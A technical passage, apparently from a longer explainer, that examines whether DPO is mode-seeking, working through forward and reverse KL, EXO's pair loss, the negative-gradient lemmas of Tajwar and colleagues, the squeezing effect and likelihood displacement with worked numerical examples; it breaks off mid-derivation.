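The simplification to beta_pi = 1 and beta_r = beta hides a further condition. Ji and colleagues state that ordinary DPO has beta_r = 1 and beta_pi = beta. The value of beta_r largely follows from how the labels are generated. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the better response with probability sigma(gap), which is the soft label for two candidates at beta_r = 1. Using beta_r = 0.1 would require the label sigma(10 * gap), which a developer can't compute without the rewards themselves.

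In DPO's own setting, the limit is therefore

```
KL( target || blended )

target(y)  proportional to pi_ref(y) * exp(r(y))
blended(y) proportional to policy(y)^beta * pi_ref(y)^(1-beta)
```

Han and colleagues write their objective in exactly this form. The target is a milder version of pi*, tilted as if beta were 1, and the blended policy is a milder version of the model that will answer users. The developer doesn't want to use either distribution. At beta = 0.1, if the policy has raised a response's odds by a factor of 22,000, the blended policy raises them by a factor of only 2.7.

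If the policy class is unrestricted, the difference does not change the optimum. The blended policy matches its target when policy(y)^beta is proportional to pi_ref(y)^beta * exp(r(y)), and taking the 1/beta power of both sides gives pi*. In a restricted class, the policy whose blend is closest to the mild target may not be the one closest to pi*.

In the earlier coin-tossing example, with beta = 0.1 and rewards of 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 1 for the five answers, the tilted optimum has two equal peaks, at the shortest and longest answers. Blending a coin-tossing policy with the reference gives another coin-tossing policy, so each best fit is easy to compute.

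| | p | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum | | 0.493 | 0.013 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.493 |
| Best by KL(pi* \|\| policy) | 0.497 | 0.064 | 0.253 | 0.375 | 0.247 | 0.061 |
| DPO's limit for unlimited K | 0.235 | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.194 | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| DPO on unlimited pairs (K = 2) | 0.229 | 0.354 | 0.420 | 0.187 | 0.037 | 0.003 |
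| Best by KL(policy \|\| pi*) | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.026 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The third row meets every condition of the theorem, because K is unlimited and the candidates come from the reference. Yet the policy produces the longest answer 0.3% of the time, while that answer has 49% of the probability under pi*. The policy is neither mass-covering with respect to pi* nor the reverse-KL fit.

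The blended policy does cover its own target. It has p = 0.47, a slight lean towards short answers, because users moderately like answer 1. To recover the policy that actually writes the text, we raise the odds p/(1-p) to the tenth power, which turns 0.89 into 0.31, a strong lean.

Here K makes hardly any difference because the reward gaps are at most 1. Preference rates therefore stay between 27% and 73%, where they are nearly linear in the gap, and pairs carry almost the same information as large sets. In the earlier example, with beta = 1 and reward gaps of almost 5, K accounted for the whole difference. Which condition matters more depends on the rewards and on beta. Ji and colleagues use beta_pi = 0.1 or 0.5 in their main experiments, so the theorem concerns a blended policy there too.

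### Can a language model represent the target?

The mean-seeking argument depends on the policy being unable to match pi*. To support this premise, Ji and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues about autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time and assign a probability to each possible next token. The proof shows that, under assumptions from computational complexity, such models can't capture every distribution that a scoring function can define.

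The difficulty is one of looking ahead. The tilted optimum scores complete responses, so its probability for the next token depends on every way the response could continue:

```
pi*(token | text so far)  =  pi_ref(token | text so far)
        * E[ exp(r/beta) | text so far + token ]
        / E[ exp(r/beta) | text so far ]
```

E is an average over the reference's continuations. Suppose the reward is high for correctly solving a hard puzzle. Checking a finished solution may be easy, but choosing its first token with the right probability can require solving the puzzle. Ji and colleagues make the same point when they call a reward model more flexible than an autoregressive generator.

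The premise is plausible, but the proof is too weak to support the conclusion. It shows that the policy class cannot represent some targets, but not that the tilted optimum for an ordinary reward is one of them, or how large the error would be. The size of the error limits how mean-seeking a forward-KL fit can be. If the class contains a policy with KL(pi* || policy) = 0.02, the best fit does at least as well. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of half their KL divergence, so that fit misplaces at most 10% of the probability.

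This doesn't settle the matter in DPO's favor, because small errors per token could add up to a large gap over a whole response. An average divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 2 over 200 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then gives no useful limit on the total variation distance.

Even a large gap wouldn't make the policy concentrate probability between two peaks. The usual picture of mean-seeking assumes a policy with only one peak, but an autoregressive model can have several. For example, its first token can determine whether the answer is short or long, and the rest of the answer can differ accordingly. Limits on what the model can compute don't translate into a limit on the number of peaks.

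### EXO's loss for pairs

Ji and colleagues propose efficient exact optimization (EXO), which swaps the order of the two distributions. With K candidates, it minimizes KL(model || label). As K grows, its gradient tends to that of KL(blended || target), and at beta_pi = 1 this is the direction that maximizes the regularized objective J. For pairs, let q be the policy's predicted probability that the preferred response wins:

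```
q = sigma( implicit reward of y_w - implicit reward of y_l )

DPO:  - log q
EXO:  q * log[ q/(1-e) ]  +  (1-q) * log[ (1-q)/e ]
```

The paper sets e to 0.001, which replaces a label that is 100% certain with one that is 99.9% certain. Without this change, the EXO loss would be infinite unless q were exactly 1.

When the policy strongly favors the wrong response, EXO's gradient becomes small and DPO's becomes larger. If the implicit rewards are equal and q is 0.5, the gradient pushing the gap between them upward has size 1.73 for EXO and 0.5 for DPO. At a gap of -5, the sizes are 0.08 and 0.99. EXO's gradient is small there because it contains the factor q * (1-q), which is then tiny, much as the factor policy(y) slows the reverse KL over responses.

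For one pair with a fixed label, EXO's loss also reaches its minimum at a finite gap of 6.9, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

DPO and EXO also differ when people disagree. If people prefer y1 to y2 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, DPO's average loss is lowest when q is also 0.73. EXO's average pair loss over the same labels is lowest at q = 0.96, a gap of 3.2, because averaging a reverse KL over two opposite labels does not give the reverse KL to the average label. With noisy labels, switching from DPO to EXO at the same beta therefore sharpens the target as well as changing the direction of the divergence. This complicates any experiment that compares them, including those in which EXO outperforms DPO.

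The conditions on the forward-KL theorem also apply to EXO. EXO's link to J requires many candidates per prompt from the reference policy, and it concerns the trained policy itself only when beta_pi = 1. With two candidates per prompt (K = 2), EXO minimizes a reverse KL between two-outcome distributions.

### Is forward KL the "wrong direction"?

The argument has since appeared in teaching material, mostly without its conditions. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) writes that DPO starts from a reverse-KL constraint but its loss optimizes a forward KL "in the reward space". Roitman calls this the "wrong direction" and says that EXO corrects it. A few pages earlier, the textbook describes standard DPO as using a mode-seeking reverse KL. That passage is about the penalty KL(policy || pi_ref), so both statements can be true, but a student could easily read them as contradictory.

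The phrase "in the reward space" is accurate if it refers to the pair-level divergence between preference labels and predictions. Roitman is also right that DPO's updates don't generally follow the gradient of J.

The word "wrong" is harder to defend, because for noisy human labels the forward direction is the one whose minimum reproduces the actual preference rates, and the derivation of DPO needs those rates to recover pi*. The direction of a divergence between labels also doesn't determine how the policy spreads probability over responses. Han and colleagues make a similar leap when they conclude that DPO minimizes a divergence between the policy and pi* from a derivation that uses only the two-candidate loss.

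The formula that Roitman prints for EXO on pairs is wrong. It swaps the policy and the reference inside DPO's loss, which reverses the sign of both implicit rewards. The result is DPO with the preference flipped, so a model trained on it would learn to favor the rejected responses.

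## The argument that the negative gradient makes DPO mode-seeking

Supervised training only raises the probability of the responses it trains on. DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected responses, and Tajwar and colleagues argue that this makes DPO mode-seeking. Their claim is about whether some high-reward responses gain probability well before the others during training.

The downward push appears in the gradient of the loss. One step of gradient descent on a single pair changes the model's parameters by

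```
step = eta * beta * w * ( g_w - g_l )

g_w = gradient of log policy(y_w),   g_l = gradient of log policy(y_l)
w   = sigma( implicit reward of y_l  -  implicit reward of y_w )
```

Here eta is the learning rate, and w is the probability of the wrong choice under the policy's implicit rewards. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. The term with g_w is the positive part of the update, and the term with -g_l is the negative gradient. Both terms have the same coefficient in DPO and in IPO, a related method that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one.

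### The lemmas

Tajwar and colleagues classify training methods with three lemmas. Lemma 6.1 concerns on-policy methods, which train on fresh samples from the current policy. For reinforcement learning, the proof is the standard rearrangement of J, which shows that maximizing J minimizes KL(policy || pi*).

The same lemma also covers on-policy weighted likelihood. In these methods the developer samples responses from the policy, gives each a non-negative weight that depends on its reward, and trains on them as in supervised learning. Tajwar and colleagues assert that such methods optimize J too, but they don't derive it. If the samples are fresh at every step, the update actually follows the gradient of the average weight, which contains no KL penalty. When every response has its own adjustable score, the score of y then changes at the rate

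```
policy(y) * ( weight(y) - average weight under the policy )
```

The factor policy(y) slows learning on rare responses, as it does under the reverse KL. A method can therefore favor responses that are already likely because it samples them more often, even without a negative gradient. DPO draws no samples during training, so Lemma 6.1 doesn't apply to it.

Lemma 6.3 concerns weighted likelihood on a fixed set of responses from the reference. If F(y) is the weight of response y, training minimizes the forward KL from a target proportional to pi_ref(y) * F(y). Tajwar and colleagues classify these methods as mode-covering. The target equals pi* only if F(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/beta), and other weights can give a target much closer to the reference. Suppose a developer draws pairs from the reference and trains only on the preferred response of each. F(y) is then twice the rate at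 which y beats a random response from the reference, so the target can at most double a response's reference probability, while pi* can multiply it by thousands. Tajwar and colleagues compare DPO with this supervised method in their experiments, and a difference between the two could come from the target as easily as from the negative gradient.

DPO falls under Lemma 6.2, which covers any update with a positive part and a negative part. It has two claims:

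- For any model and any step of training, some dataset of preferred and rejected responses exists for which the negative part makes the margin, log policy(y_w) - log policy(y_l), grow at least as fast as it would without it.
- If the inner product of g_w and g_l is also zero or less on average over the dataset, the negative part leaves the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely than the positive part alone would.

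Neither claim is about modes, and Tajwar and colleagues state that contrastive methods such as DPO "do not optimize the reverse KL-divergence". Their account connects DPO to mode-seeking through a remark, just before the lemma, that the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to the responses the policy already favors. If this were true of the whole DPO update, it would justify calling DPO mode-seeking, but the lemma doesn't prove that it is.

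### What the theorem on the two divergences compares

The rest of the theory concerns the two divergences themselves. Lemma 6.4 gives the update that each direction of KL produces when every response has its own score. The earlier example with responses a, b and c used these rates. Theorem 6.5 uses them to compare, in three cases, how fast the log-ratio of two responses changes in a single step.

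In the first case, the policy gives two responses the same probability p, but the target gives them different probabilities q1 and q2. Per unit of step size, the log-ratio changes by

```
minimizing KL(pi* || policy):   q1 - q2
minimizing KL(policy || pi*):   p * log(q1/q2)
```

Tajwar and colleagues summarize this case by saying that the reverse KL moves probability more aggressively, but that is true only if the policy gives each response a large enough probability p. For example, if the target probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10 and p is 0.30, the reverse KL changes the log-ratio by 0.42 and the forward KL changes it by 0.30. If p is 0.05, the forward KL still changes it by 0.30, but the reverse KL changes it by only 0.07. The two changes are equal at p = 0.22, a kind of average of the two targets. The theorem includes this condition as an unspecified constant that p must exceed. So the forward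 KL changes the log-ratio faster for good responses that the policy rarely produces, which are the ones that training most needs to find.

In the second case, which gives mode-seeking its name, two responses have the same target probability, well above what the policy gives either of them, but the policy gives one a higher probability than the other. Minimizing the forward KL narrows this gap, while minimizing the reverse KL can widen it. At the start of the earlier example, where a was more probable than b, the log-ratio of a to b changed by -0.09 per unit step under the forward KL and by +0.27 under the reverse KL.

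In the third case the policy produces both responses far too often, and the reverse KL reduces the more likely one more strongly. If three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and targets of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the log-ratio of the first to the second falls by 0.34 under the reverse KL and by 0.20 under the forward KL.

All three cases compare the forward KL with the reverse KL. The theorem doesn't involve pairs, labels or rejected responses, so it would be relevant to DPO only if DPO's updates resembled those of the reverse KL. To check this, we have to work out a DPO step in the same setting.

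### One DPO step with independent scores

We again assume that every response has its own score. The derivative of log policy(y) with respect to the score of z is 1 - policy(z) if z is y, and -policy(z) otherwise. With s = eta * beta * w, the two parts of the update change the scores as follows.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Any other response z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive part | +s * (1 - policy(y_w)) | -s * policy(y_l) | -s * policy(z) |
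| Negative part | +s * policy(y_w) | -s * (1 - policy(y_l)) | +s * policy(z) |
| Full DPO step | +s | -s | 0 |

The negative part raises the score of every other response in proportion to its probability, so the most likely response gains the most. Tajwar and colleagues describe this effect. But the positive part lowers the same scores by the same amounts, so the two cancel. A full DPO step therefore changes only the scores of the two responses it compares. The probabilities of all the other responses rise or fall by a common factor, so their proportions stay the same.

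In this example, four responses have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and people prefer the third to the fourth. With s = 1, the update and its two parts give these results.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 (preferred) | Response 4 (rejected) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| Full DPO step | 0.408 | 0.245 | 0.333 | 0.015 | 1.14 |
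| Negative part alone | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| Positive part alone | 0.328 | 0.241 | 0.380 | 0.051 | 1.23 |

The negative part alone does what the mode-seeking argument predicts. Only response 1, which was already the most likely, gains probability, and even the preferred response loses some. In the full step, response 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.408, and its odds against response 2 stay at 5 to 3. The negative part alone would raise those odds to 2.04 to 1, and the positive part alone would lower them to 1.36 to 1.

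A weaker version of the claim holds if the baseline is supervised training on the preferred response alone. The full step leaves the mode with a probability of 0.408, against 0.328 for the supervised step, so the negative gradient does shift probability towards the mode. But it does this by undoing part of the flattening that the positive part causes, and the mode still ends with less probability than it had before the step.

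The cancellation requires the positive and negative parts to have equal coefficients. Lemma 6.2 allows them to differ, with c1 for the positive part and c2 for the negative. The score of any other response z then changes in proportion to (c2 - c1) * policy(z), so an update that weights the negative part more heavily favors the mode. One method that Tajwar and colleagues tested does this by raising the best of ten responses and pushing down the other nine, each with the same coefficient as the best, until their probabilities fall below a threshold. Evidence from that method doesn't carry over to DPO, which pairs each rejected response with one preferred response of equal weight.

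### A larger margin is not a mode

The first claim of Lemma 6.2 holds in the example. The full step raises the ratio of response 3's probability to response 4's from 3 to 22, while the positive part alone raises it only to 7.4. But the preferred response ends with a lower probability when the negative part is included (0.333) than when it is left out (0.380), so the margin is larger because the rejected response's probability falls further.

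To prove the claim, Tajwar and colleagues calculate how much the negative part adds to the growth of the margin. To first order, meaning for small steps, it adds

```
step size * c2 * ( |g_l|^2  -  g_w . g_l )
```

If y_l is drawn from the policy, g_l averages to zero, so the second term does too, and the bracket must be non-negative for at least one choice of y_l. (The paper has c1 in front of the first term where its algebra gives c2, but the argument still works with c2.) With independent scores, the bracket equals 1 + policy(y_w) - policy(y_l), which is non-negative for every pair.

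Tajwar and colleagues' proof establishes a result about one small step, and it is weaker when they extend it to a whole run. They compare the two updates from the same parameters and then repeat the comparison step by step. After the first step, however, the runs with and without the negative part have different parameters and gradients, so the comparison no longer applies as written. The suitable rejected response may also change from one step to the next.

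Even if it did hold for whole runs, a growing margin would be a poor sign of mode-seeking. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, point out that a DPO step on a pair widens that pair's margin in any model, to first order, because the growth is proportional to |g_w - g_l|^2, which cannot be negative. In two training runs they plot on a summarization dataset, the margin grew both times, but the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both rose in one run and both fell in the other. The margin also compares just two responses, so it doesn't show how the policy divides the remaining probability among thousands of others.

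### When the negative gradient helps the preferred response

The second claim of the lemma says more, because it concerns the probability of the preferred response itself. It requires the inner product of g_w and g_l to be zero or less. With independent scores and two different responses, this is

```
g_w . g_l  =  (sum over all y of policy(y)^2)  -  policy(y_w)  -  policy(y_l)
```

The condition is therefore that the pair's total probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all responses. That sum is the chance that two independent samples from the policy are the same response. In the example, the sum is 0.365 and the pair's total probability is 0.20, so the inner product is +0.165 and the condition fails. As the table shows, the full step raises the preferred response's probability less than the positive part alone does.

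In this example, the condition holds exactly when a small step using only the negative part would raise the preferred response's probability. Probability taken from a rejected response goes to the responses that are probable enough to gain from it, and response 3, with a probability of 0.15, is not one of them.

Tajwar and colleagues note that some rejected response always satisfies the condition. The current mode always does, because the largest probability in a distribution is never smaller than the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose people prefer response 3 to response 1. The pair's total is 0.65, well above 0.365. A full step with s = 1 gives probabilities of 0.195, 0.319, 0.433 and 0.053. The preferred response reaches 0.433, against 0.380 with the positive part alone, so the negative gradient does speed up learning, as the lemma predicts. It does this by taking probability away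 from the mode, which falls from 0.50 to 0.195. The pairs that most reliably satisfy the condition are therefore those that move probability away from where it is already concentrated.

The condition isn't rare, though. If both responses in each pair are sampled from the policy and they differ, the inner product is negative on average, about -0.29 for the four responses above. So on a dataset of such pairs, the negative gradient helps the preferred responses on average, at least while every response has its own score. This supports the finding of Tajwar and colleagues that contrastive training learns faster than supervised training, but it doesn't show whether the faster learning favors one good response over another.

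Yuan and colleagues give a more general account of the same inner product, which lets us place the lemma's condition on a scale. For one DPO step in any model, to first order:

| Inner product of g_w and g_l | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| Zero or less | Rises at least as much as it would with the positive part alone |
| Between zero and \|g_w\|^2 | Rises, but by less |
| Above \|g_w\|^2 | Falls |

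In the four-response example, \|g_w\|^2 is 1.065 and the inner product is 0.165, so the step falls in the middle row. With independent scores, a step on one pair can never fall in the bottom row, because \|g_w\|^2 exceeds the inner product by 1 - policy(y_w) + policy(y_l), which is always positive. With a language model, a step can fall there because the responses share parameters. Yuan and colleagues show in simplified settings that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens. The premise of the lemma's second claim is therefore likely to fail when the preferred and rejected responses are nearly identical.

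### From one step to a whole run

A single pair says little about the order in which several good responses rise. For that we need many pairs at once. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze DPO with independent scores, exact gradients and every pair of responses equally common. Up to a constant, the score of y changes at the rate

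```
rate for y = sum over y' of [ P(y beats y') - q(y,y') ]

q(y,y') = sigma( implicit reward of y  -  implicit reward of y' )
```

DPO pushes a response up when the policy's implicit rewards underestimate how often that response wins. Under the reverse KL, the whole rate at which a response changes is multiplied by policy(y), so rare responses grow slowly. DPO's rate has no such factor, even though half of every DPO update is a negative gradient.

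Shi and colleagues prove that this process converges to the tilted optimum. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, training starts at the reference, and the learning rate is suitable, then after T steps the difference between any two implicit rewards is within 0.588^T of the true difference. After ten steps the error is at most 0.005. In this setting, DPO can therefore be mode-seeking only on the way to the optimum.

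The path isn't mode-seeking either. Two responses with equal rewards start with equal implicit rewards and have equal rates, so their probabilities rise by the same factor at every step. If the reference produces one of them ten times as often as the other, so do every later policy and pi*. This is close to mode-covering behavior by Tajwar and colleagues' definition.

In the earlier comparison of the two divergences, the policy starts at 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89, and the target is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. DPO favors the leading response, a, less than minimizing either divergence does. If the starting policy is the reference and beta is 1, response b has the highest reward, since its probability must grow 45-fold. DPO on equally common pairs then raises b's score about 14 times as fast as a's. By the time a reaches 0.44, b is at about 0.36, and a then approaches 0.45 from below. Minimizing the forward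 KL raised a to 0.49, slightly above its target, and minimizing the reverse KL raised it to 0.74 before b caught up.

This result depends on every pair being equally common. If the reference supplies the pairs, b appears in few of them, and its score initially rises about one-ninth as fast as a's. Response a then passes 0.6 while b is still below 0.05, much as it does under the reverse KL. Response b falls behind because it rarely appears in a comparison, not because of the negative gradient. The positive part alone also starts with a ratio of about nine to one.

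### The reply from early stopping

Tajwar and colleagues answer the objection that DPO and supervised methods could share an optimum by pointing out that developers often stop training early to prevent overfitting, usually before the loss reaches zero. This is a sound reason to study the path that training takes, and it means the convergence result of Shi and colleagues can't settle the dispute alone.

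To make DPO mode-seeking, however, the reply also needs an early-stopped DPO policy to be more concentrated than its target. With independent scores and equally common pairs, it usually isn't. When the reward gaps are at most about 1, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, and all the implicit rewards approach their final values in step. If training stops when they have covered a fraction f of the distance, the policy is approximately

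```
policy(y) proportional to pi_ref(y) * exp( f * r(y) / beta )
```

This is the tilted optimum for a larger coefficient, beta/f. In the earlier example, the reference produces ten responses equally often, with rewards from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The tilted optimum at beta = 0.1 gives the best response a probability of 63%. A run that stops halfway reaches roughly the optimum for beta = 0.2, where that probability is 40%. In this setting, stopping early leaves the policy more varied than its target and closer to the reference than the target is.

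The reply is stronger for a real language model, where the cancellation is no longer guaranteed. Write g_z for the gradient of the log-probability of some third response z. To first order, a DPO step changes that log-probability by

```
eta * beta * w * ( g_z . g_w  -  g_z . g_l )
```

If each response has an independent score, this has the same value for every z outside the pair. In a network, z gains more if its gradient resembles that of the preferred response and less if it resembles that of the rejected one. A response may gain because it is similar to y_w or because it is already likely, and the algebra doesn't determine which effect is larger.

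In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two parts of the update inside trained networks. They trained models to completion and recorded the final models' responses to held-out prompts. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they calculated whether a small step along the positive or the negative part would make those responses more likely. They generated the responses by always taking the most likely next token, so the test shows roughly which part of the update raises the probability of the final policy's most likely answers.

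The negative part moved the model steadily towards its final responses in a method that only pushes responses down, but not in DPO. On prompts like those in DPO's training data, the positive part produced most of this movement, and the negative part had no clear effect on it. On a related but different set of prompts, the positive part contributed more early in training and the negative part contributed more later, in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B.

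Wang and colleagues conclude that analyzing a single negative update can mislead when the loss also contains a positive part and training lasts many steps. Their results fit the four-response example, where the negative part added probability to the mode only when it acted alone. The results don't rule out mode-seeking, since a response can be the most probable at the end of training without having been so at the start. Independent scores also can't explain the late role of the negative part on unfamiliar prompts, so whether the negative gradient concentrates a language model's policy depends on how a change to one response spreads to others through the shared parameters.

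## Where the removed probability goes in a language model

When every response has an independent score, the positive and negative parts of a DPO step cancel for all responses outside the pair. But a language model generates a response one token at a time, each in the context of the prompt and the tokens before it, so the two parts of the update often act in different contexts.

### After the responses diverge

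Suppose the preferred response begins "Boil the rice" and the rejected one begins "Boil the pasta". If every context had its own separate score for each possible next token, a DPO step would change those scores as follows.

| Position | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| "Boil" and "the" (same token, same context) | None |
| The third word (different tokens, same context) | "rice" rises, "pasta" falls, all others stay the same |
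| Later words of the preferred response | Positive part only |
| Later words of the rejected response | Negative part only |

The cancellation therefore holds only until the responses diverge. In the contexts that follow "Boil the pasta", nothing offsets the downward push.

With separate scores, this concentration would hardly matter, because it would occur in a branch that the model rarely enters after the step. Suppose "rice" and "pasta" each have a probability of 0.50, and "pasta" has four possible continuations with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The rejected response uses the least likely one. A step with s = 1 raises the most likely continuation from 0.50 to 0.58, but it also lowers "pasta" from 0.50 to 0.12. The probability of "pasta" followed by that continuation therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.07.

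Real contexts share parameters, so a push in one context also changes predictions in others. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple case, summarized in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), in which two responses differ in a single token. In this case, the preferred response loses probability on the tokens after the difference. Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.9 after the preferred token and 0.6 after the rejected one, and that a change in either context carries over fully to the other. The upward push on that word is proportional to 1 - 0.9 and the downward push to 1 - 0.6, so the net push is down. With s = 1, the word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.83 in the preferred response and from 0.6 to 0.45 in the rejected one, so both responses become less likely while the margin between them grows.

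### The squeezing effect in one softmax

Ren and Sutherland study what the negative part does where nothing cancels it. They consider a single softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and push down one token y. The scores move as they did for whole responses under the negative part alone, so for small steps the log-probability of another token i changes by

```
s * ( p(i) + p(y) - S ),    S = sum over all j of p(j)^2
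```

Another token gains probability only if its probability exceeds S - p(y). The most likely other token always meets this condition, and Ren and Sutherland prove that it gains for a step of any size. They call the flow of probability towards it the squeezing effect. The table gives the rate of change of each log-probability per unit of s, for the four continuations above.

| Token pushed down | Token 1 (0.50) | Token 2 (0.30) | Token 3 (0.15) | Token 4 (0.05) |
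|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | -0.365 | +0.435 | +0.285 | +0.185 |
| Token 3 | +0.285 | +0.085 | -1.065 | -0.165 |
| Token 4 | +0.185 | -0.015 | -0.165 | -1.265 |

Pushing down the most likely token spreads its probability over all the others, whereas pushing down the least likely one raises the probability of only token 1. Two of the trends that Ren and Sutherland describe follow from the formula. The effect is stronger when the rejected token is already unlikely, because p(y) is small, and when the distribution is peaked, because S is large.

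An unlikely token has little probability to lose, so when training pushes it down, most of the top token's gain must come from other tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.1499 and 0.0001 and training pushes down the last, that token supplies only 0.2% of the first token's gain. The rest comes from the second and third tokens, even though neither was labeled as rejected.

The factor w, which scales each DPO update, falls as the policy learns the pair, but slowly when beta is small. At beta = 0.1, w drops only from 0.50 to 0.27 as the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one grow 22,000-fold relative to the reference. The updates are therefore still scaled by more than half the initial factor long after the rejected response has become negligible.

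*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a similar account of "rich-get-richer" dynamics, but its formula has an extra factor p(y) because its method lowers the error token's probability rather than the logarithm of that probability. This factor shrinks the downward push as the token becomes rare. DPO doesn't have this factor because it lowers the logarithm and works from a fixed dataset.

### Tracking the responses during DPO

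To test the account in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 preference examples from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, whose responses these models had not generated. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared responses that were never paired with those prompts in training: rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses, preferred responses to other prompts, random English sentences and shuffled words. They recorded how the log-probability of each type of response changed during training.

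Under supervised training, the probability of the preferred response rose steadily. Under DPO, it typically rose briefly and then fell, though more slowly than that of the rejected response. Rephrasings of the preferred response lost probability faster than the original but more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, which suggests that DPO's upward push on the preferred response and its downward push on the rejected one both spread to similar text. In the main DPO run, every type of prepared response lost probability.

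The missing probability appeared in the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland took the current model's highest-probability token at each position in the preferred response and summed the log-probabilities. This sum rose from -113 to -63 over eight epochs of DPO, whereas the log-probability of the preferred response had risen only from -130 to -90 during supervised training. Longer supervised training before DPO, which makes the model's predictions more peaked, also made the probabilities of the other responses fall faster, as the softmax analysis predicts.

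This is good evidence that the next-token distributions became sharper. It is weaker evidence about which tokens gained probability, because each measurement uses whichever token is most likely at the time, and that token may change during training. Each prediction is also based on the preceding words of the preferred response instead of the model's own output, so the top tokens strung together may not form a response the model would produce.

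The theory also leaves out the half of the update that pushes the preferred response up. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this upward push cancels the downward one when the contexts are identical, and they leave how the two interact in other cases to future work. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), restates the explanation and adds that each further push squeezes harder as DPO makes the rejected response less likely, which would explain why the preferred response's probability rises first and falls later.

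Ren and Sutherland compared off-policy and on-policy training only in a simulated classifier with 50 classes. To imitate on-policy DPO, whose rejected responses come from the policy and so tend to be likely, they pushed down the most likely class. The probability it lost moved to the other likely classes, and the rest barely changed. To imitate off-policy DPO, they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001. The most likely class gained probability and all the others lost it, including those that had been fairly likely. They did not track on-policy DPO in a language model, because its responses change with every round and a fixed set of probes is hard to apply.

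### Training on the rejected responses first

If pushing down responses that are already unlikely causes the problem, one remedy is to make them likely before DPO. Ren and Sutherland did this by running supervised training on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then applying DPO as usual. The top-token sum rose more slowly, and the other responses lost less probability.

They compared the resulting Qwen1.5-1.8B model with one trained in the standard way, using up to 1,000 test prompts and two language models as judges. Before DPO, the modified model won about 47% of comparisons according to both judges, as expected after training on worse answers. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku.

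The improvement is consistent with the squeezing explanation but does not rule out others. The supervised model is also the reference policy for DPO, so the extra training changes pi_ref and therefore the tilted optimum. Some of the gain could come from this change in target, or from a reference that gives more probability to a wide range of reasonable answers.

### Concentration on whose mode?

Squeezing comes closest to supporting the mode-seeking argument, since it makes an already likely output more likely. But the mode it strengthens is the policy's own. The formula for the push contains the current probabilities and no rewards, so the top token gains probability whether or not people like it. Ren and Sutherland note that squeezing may just reinforce the model's earlier biases, and they link this to the repeated phrases that some models produce after DPO.

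If pi* gives the same four tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.79 and 0.01, token 3 is the best and people are right to reject token 4. A step that only pushes down token 4, with s = 1, changes the policy from 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.58, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.01. The reverse KL, KL(policy || pi*), rises from 0.97 to 1.09, and the forward KL, KL(pi* || policy), rises from 1.03 to 1.19. The policy has become more concentrated and has moved away from its target by both measures.

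If the reference model already gives the best answers the highest probability, squeezing will look like successful mode-seeking, because both concentrate probability on the same answers. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to choose prompts for which the reference model's most likely answer is poor.

### When the preferred response falls

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even though the loss has decreased. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

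Razin and colleagues produced displacement where the squeezing argument doesn't apply, so it is not always a symptom of squeezing. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After an epoch of supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. Both answers were single tokens in the same context, so the positive and negative parts cancelled at the level of the scores, but the preferred token still lost probability. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs.

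| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 |

When the preferred and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the removed probability mostly went to variants of the preferred answer, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, it often went to an answer with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely.

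The explanation lies in how a language model computes scores. It represents the context as a hidden vector h and each token z as another vector, W_z, the token's unembedding. The score is their inner product. A DPO step on two single tokens moves h, and this changes every token's score:

```
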